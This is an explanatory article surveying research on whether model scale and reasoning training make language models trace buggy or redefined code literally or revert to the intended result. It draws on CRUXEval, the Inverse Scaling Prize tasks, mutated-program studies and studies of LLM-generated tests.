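# Effects of scale and reasoning training on whether language models trace buggy code literally

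## What it means to trace buggy code literally

Language models often have to work out what code does without running it, such as when they review a change, look for a bug or explain an unfamiliar file. When code works, its names and layout are a fair guide to its result. Faulty code does something other than what its author intended, and a model asked for the program's result may give the intended one instead. Researchers disagree about whether larger models, and models trained to reason at length, make this mistake less often or more often.

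A short Python function is enough to show it:

```python
def sum_to_n(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total
```

Going by the name, `sum_to_n(5)` should add the whole numbers from 1 to 5 and return 15. It returns 10. Python's `range(1, n)` starts at 1 and stops before it reaches n, so the loop never adds the 5. The author needed `range(1, n + 1)`. Line by line, `total` starts at 0 and the loop runs four times:

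| i | total before | total after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 |

Literal tracing means working out what a program does by following its statements exactly as written, including any bugs. Suppose a program is meant to add the integers from 1 to 5, but its loop stops after adding 4. Tracing it literally gives 10. An answer of 15 is an intent-driven error, a wrong answer that matches what the author apparently wanted the code to do. An answer of 9 is a slip, which matches neither the actual nor the intended result and probably comes from adding 4 to 6 incorrectly.

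These labels sort answers, and they are only a rough guide to causes. A model could reach 15 by trusting the name, or by tracing every line with care while wrongly believing that `range` includes its end point. The input matters too. For n = 0 the faulty function and the repaired one both return 0, so a correct answer there says nothing about how the model got it. Only inputs on which the two results differ can separate the cases. For such an input, the three outcomes have probabilities that sum to one:

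$$p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{intent}} + p_{\text{slip}} = 1$$

Accuracy is only the first term. It rises whenever the combined rate of the two kinds of error falls, so it can rise even as intent-driven errors become more common, provided slips decrease by more. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented model | Correct | Intent-driven | Slip | Intent-driven share of all errors |
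|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (small) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 25% |
| B (larger) | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 71% |
| C (larger) | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% |

Model B is 25 points more accurate than Model A but also gives the intended result more often. Model C gives the intended result less often than A, but most of its wrong answers are intent-driven, so a reader who looked only at its wrong answers might conclude that the problem had grown. Finding out whether intent-driven errors became more frequent therefore requires counting them as a share of all answers, as the middle column does, rather than reporting only accuracy or only the mix of errors.

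### The task and the models

Output prediction is the task of stating a program's result for a given input without running it. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this task with 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. It leaves out heavy arithmetic so that a good programmer could solve each one in about a minute. The sample functions are named `f`, which gives no hint of their purpose. One of them removes every trailing "a" from a string and then every trailing "e". Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string still ends in "e" when the first step runs, so that step removes nothing. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which is hard to call anything but a slip, since the name `f` suggests no intent. If the function had been called `strip_suffix`, the same answer would look as if GPT-4 had followed the purpose suggested by the name instead of the code.

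Current models do far better on short programs but still make more errors on longer runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models with tools and code execution disabled. The strongest setting correctly predicted 93.0% of final outputs on shorter runs and 77.0% on longer runs of the same programs. The programs were contest solutions, textbook algorithms and a library routine, with no planted faults, so the scores mostly measure slips.

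To detect intent-driven errors, researchers need a program whose intended result they know. They usually take a working program and change one operator, number or keyword so that its output changes. If a model is shown this mutated program and gives the output of the original, researchers can count that as an intent-driven error. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) calls this reversion.

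Scale here means the size of a model in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Comparisons are cleanest within one model family, where a developer trains several sizes in much the same way, because models from different companies differ in more than size. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) instead count a model as larger if it took more computation to train, whether the extra went into parameters or data.

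Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its steps before it answers, with no special training. It helps with tracing because the model can write down each new value of `total` and refer back to it. In tests by Gu and colleagues, it raised GPT-4's score on output prediction from 63% to 81%.

Reasoning training builds that habit into the model. It usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes long attempts at a problem and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct answers. Another form, which needs less compute, trains a model on another model's written reasoning. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, were the first well-known models with reasoning training. Many later models have a setting that controls how long they reason before answering. The setting "off" can be a loose label. In the 2026 benchmark,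 for example, it means the provider's minimal level for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two opposed expectations

A model's prior is what its training leads it to expect before it takes the given text into account. For a function called `sum_to_n`, the prior strongly favours n(n + 1)/2, because all correct versions return that value. If larger models have stronger priors about what code usually does, they should more often answer 15 for `sum_to_n(5)`, even when a bug makes the function return something else. McKenzie and colleagues give stronger priors as one likely cause of inverse scaling, in which performance falls as models get larger. However, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that only four of the eleven tasks they studied kept that trend in still larger models.

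Larger models follow text and keep track of values better, which supports the opposite expectation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running sum. This task is almost the same as the loop in `sum_to_n`. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, all but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones kept the sum correct for many more turns. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, went wrong within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

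Small gains per step matter because errors compound. If errors are independent and a model gets each addition right with probability p, it gets all t additions right with probability p^t. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the chance of a correct trace from 81% to 96% for the four additions in `sum_to_n(5)`, and from under 1% to 37% for the hundred additions in `sum_to_n(101)`. Independence is a simplification, since Sinha and colleagues found that models became more likely to err once the conversation contained their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning training fixed this, but greater size did not. Their task has no intended result that differs from the actual one, so it shows that scale reduces slips but does not test errors that come from following the code's intent. The shortcut n(n + 1)/2 takes about as much work for 101 as for 5, so it may become more attractive relative to tracing as loops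 get longer.

One can picture the choice between the two answers as a balance:

$$\log \frac{P(15)}{P(10)} = \text{pull of the prior} - \text{pull of the code as written}$$

The two pulls are a metaphor, not a claim about what happens inside a model. If scale strengthens both, the direction of its net effect depends on which one grows faster, and we can only find that out by measuring.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, observed two such trends in one model family, Cerebras-GPT, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They placed a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital and measured how much it raised the model's score for the wrong city. The boost fell from 9.69 to 2.30 as the models grew. When they used an unrelated word instead, the boost to that word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Larger models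 copied arbitrary text more readily but were less influenced by text that contradicted what they had learned. That helps when the text misstates a fact about Germany, but a model that discounts `range(1, n)` because the function is named `sum_to_n` will wrongly answer 15. These models are small by current standards and the experiment contains no code, so the parallel is only suggestive.

Reasoning training could also either help or hurt literal tracing. A model that writes down `total` after each pass through the loop relies less on guessing. Sinha and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four steps in one go, while its reasoning-trained version, R1, managed over 100. But a model that reasons at length can also infer from the apparent bug that the programmer meant n + 1, and then answer for the repaired function.

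### When the intended result is the one wanted

Sometimes a model should give the intended output instead of the actual one, as when a programmer asks for a test of `sum_to_n`. The test should expect `sum_to_n(5)` to equal 15, so that it fails and exposes the bug. If it expects 10, it passes and the bug goes unnoticed. When models write tests for faulty code, they tend to record its actual behavior, which is the opposite of an intent-driven error.

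Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, used code from 24 Java repositories. They showed models a method and a test, and asked whether the test's expected result was correct. In one condition the method was the original; in another it contained a planted fault, but the expected result was still correct. With the surrounding class included in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted the correct expectation 60.3% of the time when shown the original method and 46.6% when shown the faulty one. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning-trained model, went from 92.5% to 65.4%. It did better in both conditions, but its acceptance rate fell by about twice as many points, as one would expect if it traced the code more faithfully and then judged the test by the trace. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy did not change the pattern.

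The same tendency appears when models write the tests themselves. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty programs that models had produced. The tests caught 25% of the faults when written from the task description alone, but about 14% when written after the faulty code. The drop was nearly the same for GPT-5-mini with reasoning and DeepSeek-V4-Flash without it.

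Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis studied the question in real projects in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026). Regression tests check that later changes don't break existing behavior. The researchers planted faults in 145 past code changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests treated the faulty behavior as correct, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Part of that gap comes from the procedure, in which the model ran each test on the faulty code and revised the test for up to six rounds until it passed. The model could therefore copy the wrong value from a failed run without tracing the code.

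Models can also err in the other direction when writing tests, by expecting what the code was meant to do instead of what it does. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, altered working programs, typically by a single line, and asked eight models for tests that would pass on the altered version. In a program that counts distinct strings, they changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so it skipped the last string and printed 9 for ten distinct strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test that expected 10. Across the study, 23,977 of 119,163 tests failed on the altered code, and over 99% of those failing tests passed on the original. By that count, nearly all the wrong expectations were intent-driven rather than slips. This exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers kept only programs for which a model's tests had all passed before the change,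 which removed most of the cases likely to produce slips.

The instructions also differed, because the models here had to describe the code they saw, while those in the Java study had to judge a test against what the code should do. The newer model did not always stay closer to the altered code. GPT-5 Mini's tests passed on that code 82.9% of the time, compared with only 56.2% for GPT-5.2's. OpenAI does not publish the size of either model, so the difference can't be attributed to scale.

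## Likelihood tests on model families of increasing size

The earliest evidence on scale comes from tests that measure the probability a model gives to two possible continuations of a prompt, one that obeys the prompt and one that is usual but doesn't obey it. The model generates no text. Researchers repeat the test on every size in a model family to see whether larger models favor the usual continuation more strongly.

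### The log-odds of the usual answer

Suppose a prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The obedient answer is 4 and the usual one is 3. With r for the redefinition and q for the question, the log-odds in favour of the usual answer are

$$\Lambda = \log\frac{P(3 \mid r, q)}{P(4 \mid r, q)} = \log\frac{P(3 \mid q)}{P(4 \mid q)} - S$$

The first term on the right is the prior, which researchers can measure by asking the question without the redefinition. S is how far the redefinition moves the log-odds toward 4, so it measures how much the model uses the prompt. The model assigns a higher probability to 3 when Λ is positive and to 4 when Λ is negative.

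In the invented models below, both terms grow with size.

| Invented model | Prior | S | Λ | Probability of the obedient answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 3 | −1 | 73% |
| Medium | 5 | 4 | 1 | 27% |
| Large, S grows slowly | 8 | 6 | 2 | 12% |
| Large, S grows quickly | 8 | 10 | −2 | 88% |

The redefinition affects the medium model more than the small one, but the medium model still follows it less because its prior grew even more. If S lags behind the prior at the next size, the model will follow the redefinition even less, which is inverse scaling. If S overtakes the prior, the model will follow the redefinition more again, a pattern Wei and colleagues call U-shaped scaling.

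Accuracy on such a test is the share of questions with Λ below zero. Many studies also report the loss, the average of log(1 + e^Λ), which increases as the model assigns more probability to the wrong answer relative to the right one. If Λ rises from 1 to 5 on a question, the answer is wrong both times, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on that question rises from 1.3 to 5.0.

A test that offers only two answers leaves no room for slips, so it measures p_correct / (p_correct + p_intent), in the notation used for `sum_to_n`. The invented Models A and B would score almost the same, 73% and 72%, although B gives the intended result on 25% of questions and A on only 15%. A falling score means that the usual answer is becoming more likely relative to the literal one, but it doesn't show how often the model would give either if it could answer freely.

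Real models do seem to gain on both terms. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same fact. Without the false statement, recall rose with model size, from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion in the Pythia family. For S, *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models, but not smaller ones, could follow example labels that contradicted what they had learned.

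With the false statement in the prompt, larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often. Across all 31 models, the rank correlation between size and the rate of memorised answers was +0.53, where +1 would mean that every larger model gave memorised answers more often than every smaller one. Part of this trend reflects missing knowledge in the small models. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the set, so they had no memory to override when they accepted a false author from the prompt. Rephrasing the question also changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by as much as 95 percentage points, so any single curve of this kind depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

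### Swapped function names in Python

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, brought the design to code. Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions, and their prompts begin by swapping two of them:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `len` prints and `print` measures length. The body should therefore be `len(print(x))`, which looks backwards but prints the length. The usual `print(len(x))` now prints x and then crashes, because printing returns `None`, which has no length.

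To build the dataset, the researchers downloaded 559 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars in December 2022. They randomly selected 1,000 functions that had a docstring (a short description of what the function does) and used at least two built-in functions in the body. Before each function, they added a line swapping two of its built-ins, chosen at random. The correct continuation was the function's original body with the two names exchanged, and the incorrect one was the original body unchanged. The two texts are identical up to the first swapped name, so everything before that point cancels out of the log-odds.

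Every model in every family preferred the wrong body every time, so accuracy was zero at all sizes and only the loss changed. The table gives the correlation between loss and model size, both on logarithmic scales. Positive values mean that larger models were more confident in the wrong program.

| Family | What it is | Correlation of size with loss |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | Meta's text models | 0.94 |
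| GPT-3 | OpenAI's text models | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions | 0.94 |
| CodeGen-multi | Salesforce's models for several programming languages | 0.46 |
| CodeGen-mono | CodeGen-multi with further training on Python | 0.10 |
| Codex | OpenAI's code models | −1.00 |
| FLAN-T5 | Google's instruction-trained text models | 0.01 |

The Codex figure means little because the family had only two sizes, and two points always lie on a line. The other families show strong inverse scaling when trained mainly on prose and a mostly flat trend when trained on code. The CodeGen-mono models, which were trained further on Python, did worse than the CodeGen-multi models they came from. In terms of log-odds, this is the expected result if the additional Python strengthened the prior about `len` and `print` more than it strengthened attention to the swap line.

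OpenAI and Anthropic did not expose probabilities for their chat models, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed those models both programs in one message and asked which was correct. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Two early Claude models got 10% to 18% right, and the larger one did better. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 both scored under 4%, and GPT-4 did no better than the older model. GPT-4 also failed to write the correct continuation in a handful of longer conversations where the researchers hinted at the solution.

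These results cover models from 2023 and earlier, and even for those models the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The wrong body was always the original text from GitHub, which some of the models may have seen in training, whereas nobody had ever written the right one. The error also differs from an intent-driven one, because the docstring asks for the length and the body that respects the swap provides it. A model that writes `print(len(x))` follows the habits of Python programmers and ignores both the code and its purpose. The matching test of literal tracing would show the model `print(len(x))` after the swap and ask what happens, and an intent-driven answer would be that it prints the length.

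### The Inverse Scaling Prize and the upturn at larger sizes

The swap test used the format of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes. Two of the winning tasks resemble reading code.

Redefine has 1,244 questions like the one about π and 462. Some of its prompts redefine nothing and only require a literal reading. One is an instruction to treat numbers as text, compute nothing, and give the first digit of 50+47. The correct answer is 5, but a model that does the sum gets 97 and answers 9.

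In Resisting Correction, which has 7,344 examples, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". The test supplies the copy up to the faulty word and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the misspelling and the correct spelling. A model that corrects the word makes much the same error as one that reads `range(1, n)` in buggy code as `range(1, n + 1)`. Human checkers agreed with the official answer on every example they sampled from either task.

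On Redefine, every model family scored above chance at its smallest size and worse at its largest, where more than half had dropped to chance or below. Scores were noisy at the sizes in between. On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the mistake, and larger ones corrected it more often. Training to follow instructions made this worse in two series, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, even though the task only instructs the model to copy.

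McKenzie and colleagues classify both tasks as "strong prior" tasks. In terms of the log-odds, their explanation is that the prior grows faster than S as models get larger, so larger models rely less on the prompt. The curves fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the contest did not measure the two terms separately. The finding about unknown book authors suggests a less interesting explanation for the smallest models' results on Redefine, which is that they can easily answer 4 because they don't know that π begins with 3.

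Wei and colleagues then ran the prize tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. The results differed between the two tasks. Guessing would score 50% on either.

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine, original prompt | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
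| Redefine, one solved example added | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Redefine, example with written steps | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |
| Resisting Correction, original prompt | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Resisting Correction, one solved example added | 95.2% | 90.9% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Resisting Correction, example with written steps | 0.8% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 98.4% |

With the original prompts, performance on Redefine kept falling up to 540 billion parameters, while performance on Resisting Correction began to improve after 8 billion but didn't return to its starting level. However, the smallest model had trained on 40 billion tokens (word pieces) and the others on 780 billion, so the steepest part of the Resisting Correction curve reflects a difference in data as well as size.

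A single solved example had a larger effect than any change in size. It flattened the Redefine curve and brought the largest model to 98.4% on Resisting Correction. The 540B model evidently could apply a redefinition or copy a typo, and had been failing partly because the prompt didn't make clear that it should. Adding written steps helped little further on Redefine. When the researchers gave no example and only told the models to think step by step, the largest one fell to 17.0% on Redefine, and on tasks where this prompt lowered scores, the models often produced no reasoning. The rows with written steps also use a stricter measure, because the model had to write the exact answer instead of choosing between two. This probably accounts for much of the 0.8%.

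To explain the U-shape, Wei and colleagues propose that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as using the ordinary value of π. In their account, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models ignore it and do the intended one. This explanation fits some of the other prize tasks better than these two, where the smallest PaLM model scored 71.5% and 92.6% and so was not guessing. That model is better described as having a weak prior and already being able to copy from the prompt.

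All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and none had reasoning training. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested reasoning models on the prize tasks. Accuracy mostly held steady or improved as the models reasoned longer, and on Resisting Correction it improved for every model.

### Redefined constants and units

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, tested 19 newer models on the Redefine task, including Llama 3 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They scored what the models wrote rather than the probabilities of fixed continuations. Their prompts changed the values of 15 constants and 16 units of measure, for instance by giving a minute 100 seconds. Some prompts assigned a constant a new number, while others gave it the value of a different constant, such as setting π to Planck's constant. The questions ranged from asking for a constant's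 first digit to posing problems that depend on the constant without naming it, such as finding the surface area of the Earth.

They counted an answer as anchored, the counterpart of reversion in code, if it was wrong after the change but would have been right before it. The counts below are out of 15 constants. The middle columns cover the hardest questions, and "after a swap" refers to the more extreme replacements of one constant by another.

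| Llama 3 size | Hard questions right before any change | Anchored after a swap, written answer | Anchored after a swap, multiple choice | Anchored on easiest questions after an extreme new value, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 70B | 12 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| 405B | 11 | 8 | 14 | 0 |

On the hard questions, the largest Llama 3 model returned to the old value far more often than the smallest. Mistral's models show the same pattern, with 4 anchored written answers from the 7B model and 11 from the 123B model. The last column covers essentially the question from Redefine, which asks for the first digit of a constant with a new value. Llama 3 hardly anchored on this easy question at any size, so the trend seen in every family in 2023 now appears in Llama 3 only on the difficult version of the task. Mistral's models anchored more often than Llama 3 on the easy questions,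 but their rate did not rise with size either, at 5 of 15 for both sizes.

Two things inflate the contrast between small and large models on the hard questions. First, a model can return to an old answer only if it could give that answer originally, and Llama 8B could give 8 of them, compared with 11 for the 405B model. This doesn't explain all of the rise in anchoring with model size, since the 70B model could give 12 and anchored less than the 405B model. Second, the smallest Llama refused to accept the redefinition in more than half of its wrong written answers, compared with about 1% for the largest, and a refusal can't count as anchored. With only 15 questions per cell, a difference of two or three answers is also weak evidence.

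The right answers to the hard questions are also disputable. Redefining π does not change the size of the Earth, so a model that gives the true surface area has arguably understood the situation. Stringli and colleagues ran no check with human readers, although the contest organisers had run one for Redefine. Multiple-choice questions further favour the old answer by listing it among the options.

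Asking for written steps did not reliably reduce anchoring. Solved examples helped more often, much as they had with PaLM. Turning on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning-trained model, lowered its anchoring rate only slightly. On the hardest swaps with written answers, the model anchored on 6 of 15 questions without thinking, compared with 9 for its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic publishes neither model's size, but the comparison shows that a newer and generally more capable model can anchor less.

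### Rules in prose and rules in code

Unlike a buggy program, the constants and misspellings above don't state rules in code. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) directly compared rules stated in code with rules stated in words, using *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing blocks of text. For example, the player controls the wall if the blocks read WALL IS YOU, and lava is harmless if they read LAVA IS SAFE.

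The researchers set up 45 game situations in which the active rules called for one move and everyday associations suggested another. They gave each model the rules once in plain English and once in a code-like form, as entries in a table that a function reads. The score is the probability of the move that follows the rules minus the probability of the move that fits everyday associations, so a negative score means the model gave the second move a higher probability.

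| Model | Rules in prose | Rules in code |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| Pythia 12B | −0.112 | 0.180 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.484 | 0.098 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.089 | 0.252 |
| Llama 3 1B | −0.098 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.157 | 0.223 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.183 | 0.290 |

In all three families, larger models relied more on the ordinary meanings of words when the rules were written in prose, but followed the rules better when they were written in code. Xu and colleagues conclude that code removes the everyday associations of words like "wall", so a large model can use its extra capacity to apply the rule.

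For the smallest Pythia and Qwen models, prose worked much better than code, and Qwen 32B still gave the rule-following move a higher probability in prose. The score is a difference of raw probabilities rather than log-odds. A model that gives the two moves 2% and 1% scores 0.01, and one that gives them 60% and 30% scores 0.30, though the ratio is two to one in both cases. Part of the rise in the code column could therefore come from larger models putting more probability on moves rather than other text. The change of sign for Pythia in prose is harder to explain that way.

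When the models had to play whole levels, size helped in both forms. On 45 levels with counterintuitive rules, Qwen2.5-7B solved 1 by naming its moves directly and the 72B version solved 3. They solved 3 and 9 when they wrote out their steps, and 5 and 24 when they wrote a Python script to find the moves. A larger model can evidently be more biased toward habit at a given step and still finish more levels, since finishing a level also requires planning and avoiding slips. Reasoning training did not remove the conflict. Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning before it named its moves, solved 28 of 45 levels with ordinary rules and 6 of 45 with counterintuitive ones, while people solved 43 and 37.

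The code column seems to contradict the Python swaps, where the rule was also in code and size did not help. The models' age alone can't explain the difference, because the Pythia models, which date from 2023, also improved with size when the rules were in code. A likelier reason is that the priors come from different sources. "Wall" suggests an obstacle because of how people use the word in prose, and a table of rules does little to support that association. The names `len` and `print` get their usual meanings from code, so putting the swap in code doesn't weaken those meanings. A function like `sum_to_n` is an intermediate case. The bug doesn't change the meaning of `range`, but the function's name is associated with thousands of correct programs, and that association also comes from code.

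### Immediate answers and announced changes

Most of these scores come from models that had to answer at once, without first writing down that π is now 462 or working through a loop one pass at a time. When researchers allowed written steps, the larger model's disadvantage often shrank, but not always. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, examined 375 comparisons that larger models had been losing. Step-by-step prompting cut the median disadvantage to zero, but a clear disadvantage remained in 96 of them. The likelihood tests are even less informative about reasoning-trained models, whose advantage lies in the text they write before answering. Fouilhé and colleagues included reasoning versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 models, which gave the memorised answer 5 points less often than the base versions, but the test stopped each answer after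 ten tokens.

The other gap is that these tests use redefinitions rather than bugs. A redefinition is explicit in the prompt, such as π being 462 or `len` and `print` being swapped, so the model only has to apply it. In `sum_to_n`, `range(1, n)` stops too early, but the missing `+ 1` is easy to overlook because the code looks ordinary, and the model has to carry its effect through every addition. That could make intent-driven errors more common than these tests suggest. On the other hand, a bug leaves Python's rules intact, so a model that applies them line by line will reach the right answer without noticing the bug.

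## Output prediction on programs with one operation changed

Output prediction on mutated programs gives the most direct evidence of whether models trace code literally, because the prompt doesn't mention the change. Yang and colleagues ran the main study of this kind in April 2025, on ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. They showed each model a working program and its mutated version in separate prompts, and asked what the program returned for a given input.

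### Building the mutated programs

The researchers used five kinds of mutation, each of which alters a single spot in the code.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator | `a + b` becomes `a - b` |
| Comparison | `a < b` becomes `a <= b` |
| Logical operator | `a and b` becomes `a or b` |
| Keyword | `continue` becomes `break` |
| Number | `1` becomes `0` |

For each program and input, the researchers tried every possible mutation one at a time and ran the results. They discarded mutants that crashed and those that returned the same output as the original, since a correct answer there, as with `sum_to_n(0)`, wouldn't show whether the model had followed the changed code. From the rest, they kept the mutant that executed the most similar set of lines to the original. Otherwise, a mutation might make an early condition always true, so the program would return on its second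 line and be trivial to trace. If no mutant survived, they also dropped that program and input from the original set.

They applied the procedure to three collections of programs that differ in how familiar they should be to a model:

- **Common list functions.** These are 112 textbook operations such as merging, slicing and binary search. GPT-4o wrote the code, with descriptive names, and three test inputs for each function.
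- **Sampled programs.** The researchers defined a small language of list operations, drew 100 random programs from it and translated them into Python, again with three inputs each. The functions and variables have names like `f1` and `v2`. One program, given the list [2, 0, 3, 1, 4], ends up returning the fourth element, and its mutant returns the third. Nobody reading the code would expect one result rather than the other.
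- **LeetCode solutions.** People submitted these to contests on the programming site LeetCode. One group has 184 problems from May to August 2023, before the training data of any tested model ended. The other has 190 problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

### One mutant, step by step

A mutant of the list function `slice` shows what the models faced:

```python
def slice(lst, start, end):
    result = []
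    for i in range(len(lst)):
        if i > start and i < end:
            result.append(lst[i])
    return result
```

The original has `i >= start`. With the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50], a start of 2 and an end of 5, the mutant runs as follows:

| i | lst[i] | i > 2 | i < 5 | result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no | yes | [] |
| 1 | 20 | no | yes | [] |
| 2 | 30 | no | yes | [] |
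| 3 | 40 | yes | yes | [40] |
| 4 | 50 | yes | yes | [40, 50] |

Tracing the mutant literally gives [40, 50]. The original program and Python's own `lst[2:5]` both return [30, 40, 50], so a model that gives that answer for the mutant has reverted. Any other wrong answer, such as [40], is a slip.

The prompt told models to execute the program "exactly as written, even if it is incorrect or incomplete", so a model that answered [30, 40, 50] couldn't have been following a request for the intended result, as it might have been in the test-writing studies. Models without reasoning training received a solved example and chain-of-thought prompting, while reasoning-trained models received only the instruction. Both kinds of model could write out their steps before answering. Each model's scores are averaged over five attempts at every problem.

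Yang and colleagues also counted reversion in the other direction, when a model saw the original and gave the mutant's output. Habit would not lead a model to the mutant's output, so this count estimates how often a model gives the other program's answer by accident. The reversion figures leave out programs that return true or false, because every wrong answer on those would match the other version's output. Accuracy and reversion therefore cover slightly different sets of problems, so subtracting both from 100% gives only an approximate rate of slips.

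### Familiar and unfamiliar code

These are the results on mutated programs, in percent, for the largest or strongest model of each kind:

| Model | Reasoning-trained | List functions, correct | List functions, reversion | Sampled programs, correct | Sampled programs, reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | no | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | no | 73.4 | 26.1 | 87.2 | 0.8 |
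| GPT-4o | no | 80.1 | 16.0 | 93.5 | 0.2 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 95.7 | 3.0 | 97.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 98.2 | 0.6 | 98.9 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | yes | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 0.0 |

On mutated list functions, DeepSeek-Coder-33B gave the original function's output more often than the correct one, although it had traced 91.7% of the unmutated versions correctly. All three models without reasoning training did better on the randomly sampled mutants than on mutants of textbook functions. Familiar code is normally easier for a model, so this suggests that the errors come from expectations about the familiar version.

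DeepSeek-Coder-33B's errors do not fit careless misreading, such as taking `>` for `>=`. Such misreadings should be about as common on the sampled programs as on the list functions, and they should occur in both directions. On the list functions, the model gave the original's output for the mutant 54.0% of the time, but the mutant's output for the original only 2.3% of the time. On the sampled programs, it was wrong more than half the time but rarely gave the original's output for the mutant, and it made the reverse error at almost the same rate, 7.0%.

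The sampled programs have neither informative names nor familiar code, so this comparison can't show which of the two matters more. The LeetCode solutions help a little, because their function names describe the task in both periods. DeepSeek-Coder-33B reverted on 29.8% of the older mutants and 16.0% of the newer ones, while its accidental rate barely changed (10.6% and 12.8%). Reversion was therefore more common on problems the model may have seen during training, even with informative names in both periods. On the newer problems, reversion still exceeded the accidental rate by a smaller margin, which Yang and colleagues attribute to coding patterns that recur across contests.

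Models also reverted more often on longer familiar functions. DeepSeek-Coder-33B reverted 77% of the time on list functions of around 15 lines. This is consistent with models relying more on the shortcut when tracing takes more work. On the sampled programs, longer code lowered the accuracy of the models without reasoning training, but reversion stayed negligible.

### Results by size

Two families in the study come in several sizes, and none of the models in them has reasoning training. The figures are again percentages on mutated programs.

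| Model | List functions, correct | List functions, reversion | Older LeetCode, correct | Older LeetCode, reversion | Newer LeetCode, correct | Newer LeetCode, reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 31.6 | 55.5 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 37.3 | 54.0 | 24.0 | 29.8 | 25.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.7 | 29.7 | 48.9 | 14.0 | 50.8 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.3 | 22.4 | 68.7 | 12.1 | 64.1 | 11.5 |
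| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 73.4 | 26.1 | 68.0 | 18.3 | 69.1 | 13.3 |

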